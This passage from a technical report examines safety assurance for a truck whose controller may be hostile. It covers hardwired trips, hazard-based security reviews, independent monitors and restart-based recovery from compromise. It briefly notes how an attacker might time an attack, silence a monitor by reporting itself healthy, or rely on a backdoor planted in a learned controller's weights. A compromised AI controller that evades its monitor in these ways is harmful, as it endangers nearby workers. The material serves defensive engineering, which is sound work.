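| Relief valve | A spring holds the valve shut until the pressure overcomes it | A vessel bursting from too much pressure | Harm from a wrong liquid level, or a pressure rise too fast for the valve's size |
| Check valve | Reverse flow pushes it shut | Liquid or gas flowing backwards | Too much flow in the right direction |
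| Speed governor or overspeed trip | Spinning weights move outwards and reduce or cut off the steam or fuel | A turbine flying apart | Damage at permitted speeds |
| Fuse | Too much current melts a wire | Overheated wiring and sustained overloads | Harmful movement at a normal current, or a brief overload |
| Mechanical stop | A solid part blocks further movement | A crane arm or vehicle passing a fixed point | Harm before that point, or an impact too hard for the stop |
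| Hardwired trip | A sensor opens a relay and cuts the power, without software | The one condition that the sensor measures | Every other condition |
| Less stored energy or material | The site keeps a smaller stock | Any accident larger than the stock could cause | Smaller accidents |
| Distance | Nobody is within reach | Injuries | Damage to property, or injury to somebody who walks in |

The most dependable of these protections don't have to act at all. For a pump that could burst its outlet pipe, Marszal's *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack* suggests a relief path, a relay that cuts off an overloaded motor, or an analogue trip, all of which have to respond when the pressure rises. It also suggests a pipe that can withstand more pressure than the pump can produce, so that no response is needed.

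A relief valve protects against one physical effect, but an attacker may be able to cause others. *A Systematic Methodology for the Identification of Major Accidents* (Iaiani, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an attacker controls both the control system and the safety system of an oil and gas plant, and works backwards from each possible release of material to the equipment that could cause it. In the section studied, the attacker could try to overpressure two vessels, but relief valves protected them. The attacker could also drive the liquid level out of its safe range in two ways, and the plant had no passive safeguard against either.

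Iaiani and colleagues add that engineers typically size relief valves for accidents, not for malicious manipulation. A valve that is large enough for one failed component may be too small if an attacker manipulates several at once. An assessor therefore needs the sizing calculation as well as proof that the valve is installed.

The truck could have a similar physical limit, such as gearing that prevents the motor from driving it faster than 3 m/s on level ground. A hostile controller couldn't accelerate beyond that speed, so the truck would need 0.75 m for the monitor's delay and 1.5 m to brake, or about 2.3 m instead of the 8.6 m needed at 6 m/s. If the loaded truck weighs 30 tonnes, its kinetic energy would fall from 540 to 135 kilojoules, and a much lighter steel barrier could hold it at the gate. However, long trips would take about twice as long. The gearing also wouldn't slow a truck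 rolling downhill out of gear, and a truck moving at 3 m/s can still kill someone.

### Why the layers must be independent

Each device covers little, so engineers combine several. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes defence in depth as a hierarchy of equipment and procedures that should prevent faults and protect against those that still occur. A safeguard counts as a protection layer only if it can prevent the accident by itself, whatever the other safeguards do. Two alarms on the same screen count as one layer, because a frozen screen hides both.

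Layer-of-protection analysis puts numbers on such an arrangement. Suppose a control failure that could burst a vessel occurs 0.1 times a year. An operator who sees the alarm fails to deal with it one time in 10, the safety system fails one time in 100, and the relief valve fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the accident rate is

0.1 × 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000 per year

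or one accident per million years. The table repeats the calculation for a compromised controller that also feeds the alarm screen.

| | Accidental control failure | Attack, safety system isolated | Attack, safety system within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous control action | 0.1 per year | Certain | Certain |
| Operator fails to respond | 1 in 10 | Certain, because the screen looks normal | Certain |
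| Safety system fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | Certain |
| Relief valve fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| **Accident** | **1 in 1,000,000 per year** | **1 in 10,000 per attack** | **1 in 100 per attack** |

The attack figures are probabilities per attack, so comparing them with the yearly rate requires knowing how often attacks happen. They do show that isolating the safety system makes an accident 100 times less likely once an attack has begun.

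The relief valve's reliability figure is more likely to remain valid during an attack than the safety system's. A relief valve usually fails because dirt or corrosion holds it shut, and the fault goes unnoticed until someone tests the valve. An intruder on the network cannot cause or detect that fault, but may be able to wait to attack until the safety system is out of service.

This advantage weakens when an attacker reaches many plants at once. If 100 such plants are attacked and none of their safety systems is isolated, the chance that at least one relief valve sticks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With isolated safety systems it is about 1%. These figures assume that the valves stick independently, which would be wrong if one contractor had neglected them all.

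In *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019) want layer-of-protection analysis to examine security for this reason. They are wary of suppliers who combine the control and safety systems in one product but argue that the two are still independent enough. That argument relies on assumptions about weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

### The security review of process hazards

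The calculation covers one scenario, but a chemical plant may have hundreds. Most plants already list them in a process hazard analysis, a study that records the causes, consequences and safeguards for each way the process can go wrong. Marszal's security review reuses that list.

1. Take a scenario from the hazard analysis.
2. Ask whether somebody in control of the plant's computers could bring about its cause. If not, move to the next scenario.
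3. Ask whether that person could also defeat every safeguard. If even one is out of reach, move on.
4. If the cause and all the safeguards can be hacked, look up how serious the accident would be and assign a security level.
5. If that level is too demanding, add a safeguard that nobody can hack.
6. Give each zone of the control system the highest level that any of its remaining scenarios requires.

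The security levels come from the IEC 62443 standards and run from 1, for casual exposure, to 4, for a highly motivated attacker with specialist skills and extensive resources. Each level is a set of design requirements, not a probability, so a plant can meet level 2 without anyone knowing how often an attack on it would succeed.

Marszal's main example is a reactor that removes impurities from a chemical by reacting it with hydrogen. The reaction gives off heat, and cool hydrogen fed in between the catalyst beds keeps the temperature down. If the flow stops, the reaction speeds up and produces more heat, until the vessel and pipes fail. Two of the three safeguards are alarms that an operator has to act on, and the third is a programmable safety function, so all three can be hacked.

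If the likely result is a fire that kills one person, the plant's risk criteria require level 2, which its staff can achieve. If the reactor could instead release a toxic cloud that kills several people outside the plant, the criteria require level 4, which most plants could reach only through difficult and expensive changes.

The review team then looks for a protection without software. A relief valve can't stop this reaction, and a stronger vessel wouldn't help because the temperature has no upper limit. So the team adds an analogue copy of the safety function. A second temperature sensor sends an electric current to a relay, which responds by cutting power to the shutdown valve, and the valve closes. The team no longer places any security requirement on the computers for this scenario.

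That conclusion is too optimistic. The analogue copy acts on the same shutdown valve as the digital function, so a stuck valve defeats both. The analogue copy can also fail by itself, which a yes-or-no question about hacking doesn't cover. In the layer-of-protection example, the scenario would pass the review because of the relief valve, although one attack in 100 would still burst the vessel. An assurance case can use the review to find the scenarios that matter and then calculate the remaining risk for each, including those that passed.

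The review is also only as complete as the hazard analysis it starts from. StJohn-Green and Wetherill warn that an attacker could cause a condition the analysts had dismissed as not credible, such as several pumps and sensors going wrong together.

Published evidence for the method is thin. In *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* (2019), Marszal and McGlone argue that ordinary engineering safeguards explain why known cyberattacks had caused so little physical damage to plants. This is plausible, but attackers may also have lacked the knowledge or the wish to cause damage. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance describes a related procedure in a 2017 technical report from the International Society of Automation. This shows that the idea has spread, but not how well it works.

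Whether the truck's monitor passes depends on how the question is worded. Marszal's article treats all programmable safety functions as hackable, so the monitor fails. The first question in Kenexis' *How to Quickly Determine if Safety Functions are Vulnerable*, a page from the consultancy that Marszal runs, is whether the safety function is connected to anything by wire or wirelessly. The monitor's only wires go to its own scanner and to relays and brakes, so it would probably pass. The stricter answer is the right one for a yard that counts suppliers and technicians among its possible attackers.

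Under the stricter answer, the yard needs a barrier or device that runs no software between the truck and a worker. The truck could have a soft bumper with a switch wired directly to the brakes. But the bumper has to be deeper than the truck's stopping distance, which is 2.3 m even at 3 m/s, so it would protect people only when the truck is creeping up to a dock. Fixed steel posts along the walkways would protect people at any speed the posts can withstand. A worker who has to stand in the lane would still depend on the monitor or on the key that cuts off the motor.

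### Consequence-driven engineering

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed a method that starts with the worst outcomes for the whole organisation. It is called Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering. Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, tell the team to assume that the attacker already has access to everything, including all passwords, understands the process and has the necessary equipment and engineers. The team then works through four phases:

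1. **Consequence prioritisation.** The team lists events that would stop the organisation from doing its essential work, and removes those that nobody could cause through computers. It scores the rest and keeps the worst.
2. **System-of-systems analysis.** The team maps everything that those events depend on, and looks for "unverified trust", meaning places where the organisation relies on something it has never checked.
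3. **Consequence-based targeting.** The team works out what an attacker would need to know and reach in order to cause each event.
4. **Mitigations and protections.** The team tries to make the event physically impossible to cause through computers. If it can't, it looks for ways to detect an attack, respond to it and recover.

In the first phase, the team gives each event a score of 0, 1, 3 or 5 on criteria such as the area affected, the length of the outage, the number of systems hit, the threat to safety and the cost. Because safety is only one criterion, a malicious update that stops the freight yard's whole fleet for a month might outscore a truck that kills one worker. An author who uses the method for a safety case should therefore keep every event that could injure somebody, whatever its total score.

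The fourth phase distinguishes protections from mitigations, which is useful in any assurance case about a hostile controller. A protection removes the attacker's ability to cause the event through computers, while a mitigation makes the attack harder, easier to notice or easier to recover from. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a storage tank whose pump is run by a programmable controller. A separate float switch physically disconnects the pump's power when the liquid gets too high, so nobody can make the tank overflow by cyber means alone. An alarm on the operator's screen would be a mitigation, and a weak one if the controller supplied the reading.

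The published results come from the laboratory itself. Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, reports that the project began in 2016 with $300,000. A trial with Florida Power and Light identified engineering changes that would stop a digital attack from spreading through the utility's network, and the company changed how it ran its digital systems. With a large natural gas company, the team examined thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the threat to a handful of compressor stations and digital assets. By July 2025 the laboratory had carried out more than 35 training and security engagements with utilities and defence sites.

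These results show that organisations can use the method and that it helps them decide where to spend money, but they don't measure how much it reduces risk. The gas example suggests that a company might prefer the method to reviewing every scenario because it can afford a few strong protections but not thousands. For a single truck with a short list of hazards, the security review is quicker.

### Simple systems that override complex ones

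In some industries, a simpler system can override a complex one. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two systems that can shut down its reactor. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reports that the primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hardwired, does much less and doesn't depend on software. Either system can shut down the reactor by itself, so a compromised primary system can't stop the secondary one from acting. The problem of what reliability to claim for the two systems together later led to new probability theory.

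The secondary system's simplicity limits what it covers. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, the primary system was designed to protect against all faults, and the secondary system against "the less unlikely faults". This division makes sense when faults occur by chance, but an attacker who could cause one of the rarer faults and disable the software would leave the plant with no working shutdown system designed for that fault. In an assurance case that assumes a hostile controller, the simple system's coverage should therefore depend on which faults an attacker could cause, as well as which happen often. A rare fault such as a burst pipe can still be left out of that coverage if no command can cause it.

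Even with the hardwired system in place, the regulator would not let the software operate until the station's owner had made an acceptable safety case for it, according to a later answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B*.

British regulators have continued to favour non-computerised safety systems. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Design Information for Non-Computerised Safety System Required* records that, when they assessed the EPR, a French reactor design, they objected that it lacked an adequate control architecture. The designers proposed a hardware-based backup. According to the Office, they also had to show that the computerised protection system would send messages over the network but receive none.

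The most recent example is a small reactor from Rolls-Royce SMR. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Step 2 assessment of Control and Instrumentation* (2024) describes a programmable protection system with a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, and a hardwired one with a target of one in 10,000. The programmable system will sometimes act first because it can shut the reactor down in a way that makes restarting easier. The assessor calls the hardwired system "an exemplar" for security and agrees that it considerably reduces the risk of a cyberattack causing a serious release of radiation.

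The assessor was less satisfied with the analysis of attacks. A trial study had assumed, without credible justification, that an attack could affect only one of the programmable system's three divisions. The company also had no method yet for checking whether its safety systems would remain independent during an attack, although it promised to develop one. These findings were about an early design, and the Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the Rolls-Royce SMR* gives December 2026 as the planned end of the final assessment.

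Railways use automatic train protection to supervise the driver, whether human or computer. The train receives a speed limit and a point it must not pass, and equipment on board continuously calculates the distance the train needs to stop. If the driver brakes too late, the equipment applies the brakes. When a computer is driving, the equipment plays the same role for the driving software as the truck's monitor does for the main controller. But modern train protection is itself software, and some versions receive their limits by radio. If an attacker could make the train accept a false limit, the equipment would enforce it.

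An older device, the mechanical train stop, needs no software on the train. An arm beside the track rises when the signal is red. If a train passes, the arm strikes a lever on the train that lets air out of the brake pipe, and the loss of pressure applies the brakes. The device acts only at fixed places and only after the train has passed the signal, so the railway has to keep enough empty track beyond the signal for the train to stop. It also depends on the signalling system to raise the arm when the signal is red. Neither the train stop nor modern train protection detects a person on the line.

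A rocket can't stop and wait, so its override is more drastic. A flight termination system shuts down the engines or breaks up the rocket if it leaves its permitted corridor. The system has its own power supply and doesn't rely on the computer that steers the rocket. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground sends the command by radio. On some newer rockets, a separate onboard computer decides, using its own navigation data and rules that engineers load before the flight. Both arrangements limit how far the rocket can go, but debris still falls, so the launch site also keeps people out of the area below.

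A forged command to a rocket's flight termination system would destroy a healthy rocket. The system can also respond correctly to a genuine command but fail to break up the rocket quickly enough. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the termination charges fired, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. An assurance case therefore needs a test or calculation of the physical effect, as well as evidence that the signal arrives and the device responds.

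### What simple protections cost

Plants had good reasons to replace their older equipment. Marszal and McGlone describe how, over a few decades, plants moved almost entirely from pneumatic and analogue controls to computers, which can perform more complex calculations and share data throughout a company. Changing a program may take minutes and doesn't require the new components or wiring that a hardwired trip would need. A trip with one fixed threshold may also be too sensitive during start-up and not sensitive enough in normal running. Computers can test themselves for faults, as Sizewell B's primary system does, whereas a stuck relief valve goes unnoticed until somebody tests it.

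StJohn-Green and Wetherill point out that an engineer could once work out the logic of a relay panel by following its wires, whereas hardly anybody can now trace a digital control system from its industrial function down to its transistors. A reviewer could check all of the old panel, which was a great advantage for an assurance case.

Adding a simple device back may be cheaper than defending the computers to a high security level. Kenexis suggests that replacing a remotely controlled device with a spring-operated one might cost a fraction as much, though it gives no figures and sells the reviews that lead to such recommendations. Beyond its price, a second trip needs its own calibration and tests, and it can stop the plant when nothing is wrong. Freeman and colleagues advise a thorough review before any such change, because it may introduce new risks.

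A plant can also lose a simple protection without anyone deciding to remove it. A modern motor overload relay may fit the same space and do the same job as the old one, but contain a processor and a network port. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects such "smart" devices in some of the Rolls-Royce reactor's electrical systems and plans to examine how the company will justify them. In the yard, a technician might replace the relay that cuts off the truck's motor with a newer model that accepts settings over a network. The brake test would give the same result as before, so the yard has to check the part itself.

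## How does the system reach a safe state and regain control?

A safeguard has to stop the truck somewhere it can safely stay, and the yard's operators eventually have to let a computer drive it again. Both steps are harder for machines that can't simply stop.

### Safe states for different machines

Engineers of automated vehicles use the SAE J3016 term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle should reach after a fault. According to *When Stopping Fails* (2026), this idea rests on the assumption that less motion means less risk. The assumption usually holds in the yard but not everywhere. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) warns that stopping alone does not necessarily make the risk acceptable. On a motorway, the hard shoulder is usually the safest place to stop. If a vehicle has stopped in a traffic lane, there is a strong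 reason for it to rejoin the traffic or try to reach the shoulder, but *Automated vehicles* (2026) points out that moving again can add risks.

Some machines must keep working, and for others stopping is a hazard. The table lists the minimum a backup controller must do in each case without help from the main controller.

| Machine | Minimum function of the backup | For how long | What it needs of its own |
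|---|---|---|---|
| Truck in the yard | Brake and stay stopped | Until somebody releases it | A scanner, and brakes that hold without power |
| Airliner | Hold a safe attitude and speed, then land | Possibly hours | Instruments, engine thrust and control surfaces |
| Pacemaker | Pace the heart at a steady rate | Until a doctor intervenes | A battery, a timing circuit and a wire to the heart |
| Nuclear reactor | Stop the chain reaction, then keep removing heat | Days or longer | Control rods, cooling water and a way to circulate it |
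| Vehicle on a level crossing | Drive clear of the tracks, then stop | Seconds | Steering, a motor and a view of the exit |

A reactor still produces about 6% of its full power as heat immediately after shutdown. If the reactor normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, the cooling system has to remove about 180 megawatts. An assurance case that ends when the control rods are in place therefore leaves out the cooling, which takes longer than inserting the rods.

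A simple backup is sometimes enough for a machine that must keep working. Littlewood and Rushby note that some pacemakers and defibrillators have a purely hardware "safety core" that backs up their more complex software. A steady pulse is less comfortable than one that adapts to exercise, but it keeps the patient alive.

Longari and colleagues treat stopping as always the right recovery for a car. They recognise that the best response for a robot working beside people may change from moment to moment, but still suggest shutting it down. Stopping is the wrong response when a car is on a level crossing or a robot arm has trapped somebody's hand.

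Suppose a railway siding crosses the yard. If the truck and trailer are 16 m long and the tracks take up 6 m, a truck that has just reached the crossing must travel 22 m to clear it. To move the truck clear, a backup controller would have to steer, drive and check that the exit was free, which would make the trusted base much larger. Even then, a compromised main controller could stop the truck on the tracks by applying the truck's brakes. A detector beside the siding that keeps the train signals at red while anything is on the crossing is simpler, and the truck's controller can't access it.

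### A reset that blanked the displays on Flight 903

On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 flying from Boston to Miami, levelled off at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1998) describes what followed. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust automatically, was off, but both pilots believed it was holding the speed at 210 knots. The aircraft slowed to about 170 knots. As the pilots pushed the throttles forward, the stall warning sounded. The aircraft rolled steeply to both sides and fell more than 3,000 feet.

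During the upset, the main flight displays went blank for two to three seconds, and only the standby instruments still showed attitude, speed and altitude. According to the first officer, the displays disappeared "when the situation was at its gravest". The computers that drew them were designed to treat a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of unreliable data, so they reset and ran a self-test even though the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

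The pilots recovered and landed in Miami. The NTSB's *Loss of control during descent, Airbus A300B4-605R, May 12, 1997* (1997) records one serious injury and one minor injury. The NTSB attributed the accident to the crew, who let the speed fall and then used poor recovery technique, so the reset didn't cause the stall. It did take away information the pilots needed to recover.

Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as its designers had specified. The mistake was to treat a high roll rate as evidence of a fault. They think a monitor with an automatic reset was probably the wrong design there, and suggest alternatives such as checksums, which can detect corrupted data without judging whether the aircraft's motion is plausible. The NTSB asked for a software change to prevent the reset during an upset. Littlewood and Rushby describe the reset as one of a data bus, whereas the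 NTSB describes a reset of the display computers.

The truck could have a similar flaw. Suppose its monitor reboots whenever the measured braking exceeds 5 m/s², on the assumption that such a reading means the sensor is faulty. An empty truck on dry concrete may brake at 6 m/s², so the monitor would reboot in the middle of an emergency stop. The reboot would be harmless only if the brakes stayed on without the monitor's signal. The yard should therefore test each automatic response in the extreme conditions that trigger it, especially since a hostile controller can trigger it deliberately.

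Designers can also make the opposite mistake and suppress a useful alarm. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A faulty fuel computer had worked out the right commands but couldn't send them to the pumps. An independent device could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. Under such a rule, a hostile controller could silence a monitor by reporting itself healthy.

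### Restarting from clean software

The truck's monitor has its own computer, but on a machine with room for only one, the backup controller has to share it with a main controller that an attacker may have taken over. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposes restarting that computer so often that an attacker never has time to cause physical harm. A restart removes whatever the attacker changed in the running software, even if nobody has detected the attack, and the machine's inertia prevents it from becoming dangerous immediately.

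The protection works in a repeating cycle:

1. A small hardware timer, separate from the processor, forces the computer to restart. The processor can set the timer only once after each restart, and the timer ignores any later attempt to change it.
2. The computer reloads its software from read-only memory.
3. The network and debugging connections stay closed, so an outsider can't interfere. The backup controller runs, using the sensors and actuators.
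4. At the same time, another program calculates how long the main controller could safely run if an attacker took it over at once.
5. If there is a safe time, the program sets the timer, opens the connections and starts the main controller. If there isn't, the backup controller stays in charge and moves the machine further from its limits until the program finds one.

Let T be the time the main controller may run and R the time a reboot takes. The program accepts a value of T if three conditions hold:

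- No commands can take the machine past a safety limit within T + R.
- From any state the machine could have reached by then, the backup controller can keep it within the limits for a fixed recovery period.
- By the end of that period, the machine is back inside the safety envelope.

An accident could happen only before the reboot ends, during the recovery period, or after that period, and each condition rules out one of these cases. The first condition includes R because the actuators keep carrying out their last command while the computer reboots.

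Abdi and colleagues applied the method to a simulated warehouse connected to a real controller and to a two-fan laboratory helicopter that moves on a fixed stand.

| | Helicopter | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | The fans must not hit the surface below | The room must stay between 20 and 30 °C |
| Reboot time | 0.39 s, measured | 10 s, assumed |
| Longest safe run time | 1.23 s | 6,235 s (1 hour 44 minutes) |
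| Average share of time available to the main controller | 64.3% | 99.9% |

In one test, the simulated attacker killed the helicopter's main control program at a random moment. In another, the attacker gave it false sensor readings. In the harshest, the attacker switched off the fans as soon as the connections opened after each restart. The helicopter never hit the surface, but under this last attack it made no progress because it spent nearly all its time rebooting or recovering. In the warehouse, the attacker turned on both heaters while it was 45 °C outside, and the system restarted before the room passed 30 °C.

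The tests covered only a few attacks, so most of the assurance comes from the three conditions. Those conditions assume that the sensor readings are correct, the actuators carry out their commands, and nobody can tamper with the timer or the stored software. If an attacker jammed a sensor, the guarantee would no longer hold.

### How long the truck's controller may run

Suppose the truck is travelling at 4 m/s, 40 m from a barrier. Its computer takes 1 s to reboot, and the motor may keep accelerating the truck at 2 m/s² during that time. When the reboot ends, the backup controller brakes at 3 m/s². If t is the total time for which the truck may accelerate, it stops before the barrier as long as

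4t + ½ × 2 × t² + (4 + 2t)² / (2 × 3) ≤ 40

The first two terms are the distance the truck covers while accelerating, and the last is its braking distance. The largest t that satisfies the condition is about 3.1 s, by which time the truck is moving at 10.3 m/s. The reboot takes 1 s of that time, so the main controller may run for about 2.1 s before the reboot must begin.

A hardware speed limit of 8 m/s lets the controller run for longer. The truck reaches the limit after 2 s, having covered 12 m, and needs 10.7 m to brake. That leaves 17.3 m, which the truck covers in another 2.2 s at 8 m/s. Braking must therefore begin within 4.2 s, so the controller may run for about 3.2 s.

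The designer can also change what happens during the reboot.

| Design | Time the main controller may run |
|---|---|
| The motor may accelerate during the reboot | 2.1 s |
| The timer also cuts the motor's power, so the truck coasts | 2.6 s |
| The timer also applies the brakes | 3.1 s |
| As in the first row, with a hardware limit of 8 m/s | 3.2 s |

The safe time shrinks as the truck approaches the barrier, even if nobody has attacked it. If an uncompromised controller holds a steady 4 m/s, it may run for 2.1 s, then 1.3 s, then 0.6 s, with a reboot after each run. The truck is then about 11.5 m from the barrier. At 11 m there is no safe time left, because the truck would travel that far during the reboot and braking, so the backup controller has to stay in charge.

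The truck can avoid most of this drawback by restarting while parked. The monitor could hold the brakes on until the reboot finished, so an attacker could not move the truck in the meantime. At 200 moves a day, a 1 s reboot before each move would take less than four minutes in total. If loading a large learned controller took a minute, the daily total would exceed three hours, so the yard might restart it once per shift instead. Between restarts, the truck would still depend on its separate monitor.

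### Other ways to restart

*FIRED* (2017) resets the controller at short intervals and rearranges its software each time, so an attack that worked before a reset may not work after it. The method also relies on the machine's inertia. In the experiments, a car's engine controller tolerated resets every 125 ms, and a quadcopter about once a second. But the design assumes that the attacker wants lasting access and will avoid destroying the machine. An attacker who wants a crash may need only one interval, so an assurance case also needs a calculation of how much harm is possible in that time.

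Software rejuvenation means refreshing software at intervals. Engineers first used it for programs that become less reliable the longer they run. Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli (2018), in *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets*, used it against attacks on a simulated quadcopter. They calculated the timing in advance, whereas Abdi and colleagues recalculate it after every restart. The quadcopter could tolerate 0.37 s of hostile control, including 0.1 s to reload the software, which left 0.27 s for the main controller to run.

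To get even that much time, Romagnoli and colleagues used protected hardware to limit the main controller's roll and pitch torques to 0.0033 newton-metres, compared with 0.05 for the backup controller. Like the truck's speed limit, this restricts an uncompromised controller as well as a compromised one. The quadcopter stayed within its limits in simulated attacks that included switching off all the propellers. The method guarantees safety against attacks on the running software, but the quadcopter can complete its mission only if the attacks are not persistent. *Software Rejuvenation for Secure Tracking Control* (2018) extends the method to machines that move from one target point to another. The extended version authenticates those points, because an attacker may control the link that delivers them.

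*A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) provides a common way to compare such designs. It describes each design as a sequence of stages, such as corrupted, restarting and under trusted control, and calculates how long a machine can spend in each stage without breaking a safety limit. The paper tests the framework on a simulated car that starts 3 units behind another car and must stay at least 2 units behind it.

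| Design | What starts the recovery | Under attack | Restarting or restoring | Under trusted control afterwards | Largest loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset with altered software, as in FIRED | A timer | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | None | 0.115 |
| Restart followed by a backup controller, as in Abdi and colleagues' design | A timer | 0.3 s | 0.1 s | At least 0.1 s | 0.132 |
| Restart after a crash | A crash that the attack causes | 0.3 s | 0.1 s | At least 0.2 s | 0.090 |
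| Several controllers with different software | A crash of one controller | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | At least 0.4 s | 0.109 |

The design that restarts after a crash loses the least distance, but it works only if the attack crashes the software. Malicious logic from a supplier could run without crashing it. A timer doesn't depend on any sign of an attack, so it's easier to defend in an assurance case that assumes a hostile controller. The simulated car was very simple, and its figures don't apply to a real vehicle.

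Al Maruf and colleagues consider the Simplex architecture, on which the truck's monitor is based, unsuitable against cyberattacks because the main and backup controllers may share a weakness. The objection is fair when both controllers run similar software or share a computer. The truck's safety case overcomes it only if the separation premise is true.

Recovery times also matter when machines depend on each other. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) simulated simultaneous attacks on three linked subsystems that together had to keep an average temperature above a limit. Two recovered in 0.0116 s, but the third took 0.140 s, and the average fell below the limit. Engineers therefore can't calculate a safe restart time for each controller by assuming the others are always working.

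### What a restart does not repair

A restart removes the attacker's changes but leaves the flaw that let the attacker in. Abdi and colleagues acknowledge that the same attack may work again, so they randomise the order in which programs start and run. This makes an attack harder to repeat, but the attacker gets many attempts. Suppose an attack on the truck has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding in each 3.1 s cycle. An eight-hour shift has about 9,000 cycles, so the attacker is almost certain to succeed at least once. The safe run time still prevents a collision, but the truck may get little work done.

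Restarting at fixed intervals without calculating a safe run time can even increase the risk of damage. If an attack is most likely to succeed soon after start-up, every restart gives the attacker another good opportunity. Abdi and colleagues worked through an example in which restarts raised the probability of damage for a long period.

A restart also provides no protection if the stored software is malicious. Abdi and colleagues assume that the original copy may contain bugs but no planted logic. Chen, Hasan and Mohan (2017), in *Securing Real-Time Internet-of-Things*, point out that any one of a controller's software vendors could plant such logic. Read-only memory would then preserve it. A restart also can't remove a backdoor in a learned controller's weights, because it loads the same weights each time.

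That stored copy may also contain the backup controller. In a design with one computer, a supplier who corrupts the copy could therefore defeat both the main controller and its backup. The truck's separate monitor is a better defence against that supplier, provided its software comes from somebody else. Bulusu notes that updating software in the field changes which parts of a system have to be trusted. If the yard can replace the stored copy over a network, an attacker may be able to replace it too.

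An attacker's changes can also persist in data that has to survive a restart. A quadcopter can't recalibrate its sensors in flight, so it has to keep its calibration figures when it resets. *FIRED* suggests moving or encrypting such data at each reset. The truck could instead keep its calibration figures in the monitor, where the main controller can't change them.

The method suits slow systems like the warehouse much better than fast ones like the helicopter. Abdi and colleagues note that a controller that must restart after only about a second may not have time to connect to a remote operator over the internet.

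Restarting can also destroy evidence, because some malicious software exists only in working memory. If the monitor has stopped the truck for no clear reason, the yard should copy the controller's memory before rebooting it. The truck can stay parked while someone finds the flaw and checks the stored software against an independently held copy. Until then, a successful reboot is weak evidence that the controller is safe to use.

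### When people can serve as the backup

A person can be the backup controller only if there is enough time to act. In the warehouse, an attacker may need more than an hour to overheat the room, so a caretaker could arrive and switch off the heaters by hand. The alarm would have to come from a thermometer that the controller can't influence, and the switch would have to cut the power directly. In the yard, a dispatcher can't be the backup because the truck, starting from a standstill, can reach a worker 6 m away in about 2.4 s.

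The person also has to know that control has changed hands. On Flight 903, the pilots were responsible for engine thrust but believed the autothrottle was still controlling it. The A300 indicated manual control with a steady amber message and three unlit green lights. The NTSB observed that such steady indications do not attract attention. Some other airliners flash a warning or sound an alert until a pilot confirms that the autothrottle is off. A dispatcher who takes over a truck should also have to confirm the change, and the prompt should come from the monitor.

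Even an alert and skilled person needs reliable information. The journalist David Learmount reported another incident in which both pilots' attitude displays went blank while their aircraft was out of control. They recovered at 10,000 feet, when they came out of the cloud and could see again. They might not have recovered if the cloud had reached the ground. An aircraft whose pilots are the backup therefore needs standby instruments that work when the main displays fail, and the pilots need to practise using them.

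Remote driving has the same requirement. If the pictures and commands pass through the truck's main controller, a compromised controller can show the remote driver an old picture of an empty lane and ignore the brake command. A separate radio, camera and connection to the brakes would avoid this, but they would become part of the trusted base and give attackers another route into the truck.

People are more useful once the truck has stopped. If it is blocking the level crossing, someone can use the key-operated hand control to move it at walking pace (1.5 m/s). Travelling the 22 m takes about 15 s, but the person with the key may take several minutes to get there, and the train signals have to stay at red throughout. If the brakes have locked or the motor has failed, the yard also needs a tow vehicle that can reach the crossing.

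## How much risk reduction can be claimed in numbers?

The yard's regulator will want to know how often the truck's safeguards are likely to fail. Multiplying failure probabilities, as in the boiler case and the layer-of-protection example, is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Two computer programs seldom fail independently, even when nobody is attacking them.

### Why two failures in 1,000 do not make one in a million

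Suppose the yard fits two safety monitors from different suppliers, and each fails on one demand in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail on one demand in a million. Littlewood and Rushby warn against claiming this figure, because some demands are harder than others. A demand that defeats one monitor is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

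For example, suppose the sun is low on 1% of demands. Each monitor fails on 10% of those demands and on no others, so it still fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 1/1,000 of all demands. But both fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1/10,000 of them, which is 100 times as often as independence would suggest. In general,

P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the monitors' average failure probabilities, and θ₁ and θ₂ are their failure probabilities on a particular demand. The covariance measures how much the two monitors tend to fail on the same demands. In the example it is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, about 100 times p₁ × p₂. Assessors rarely know the covariance for a real system.

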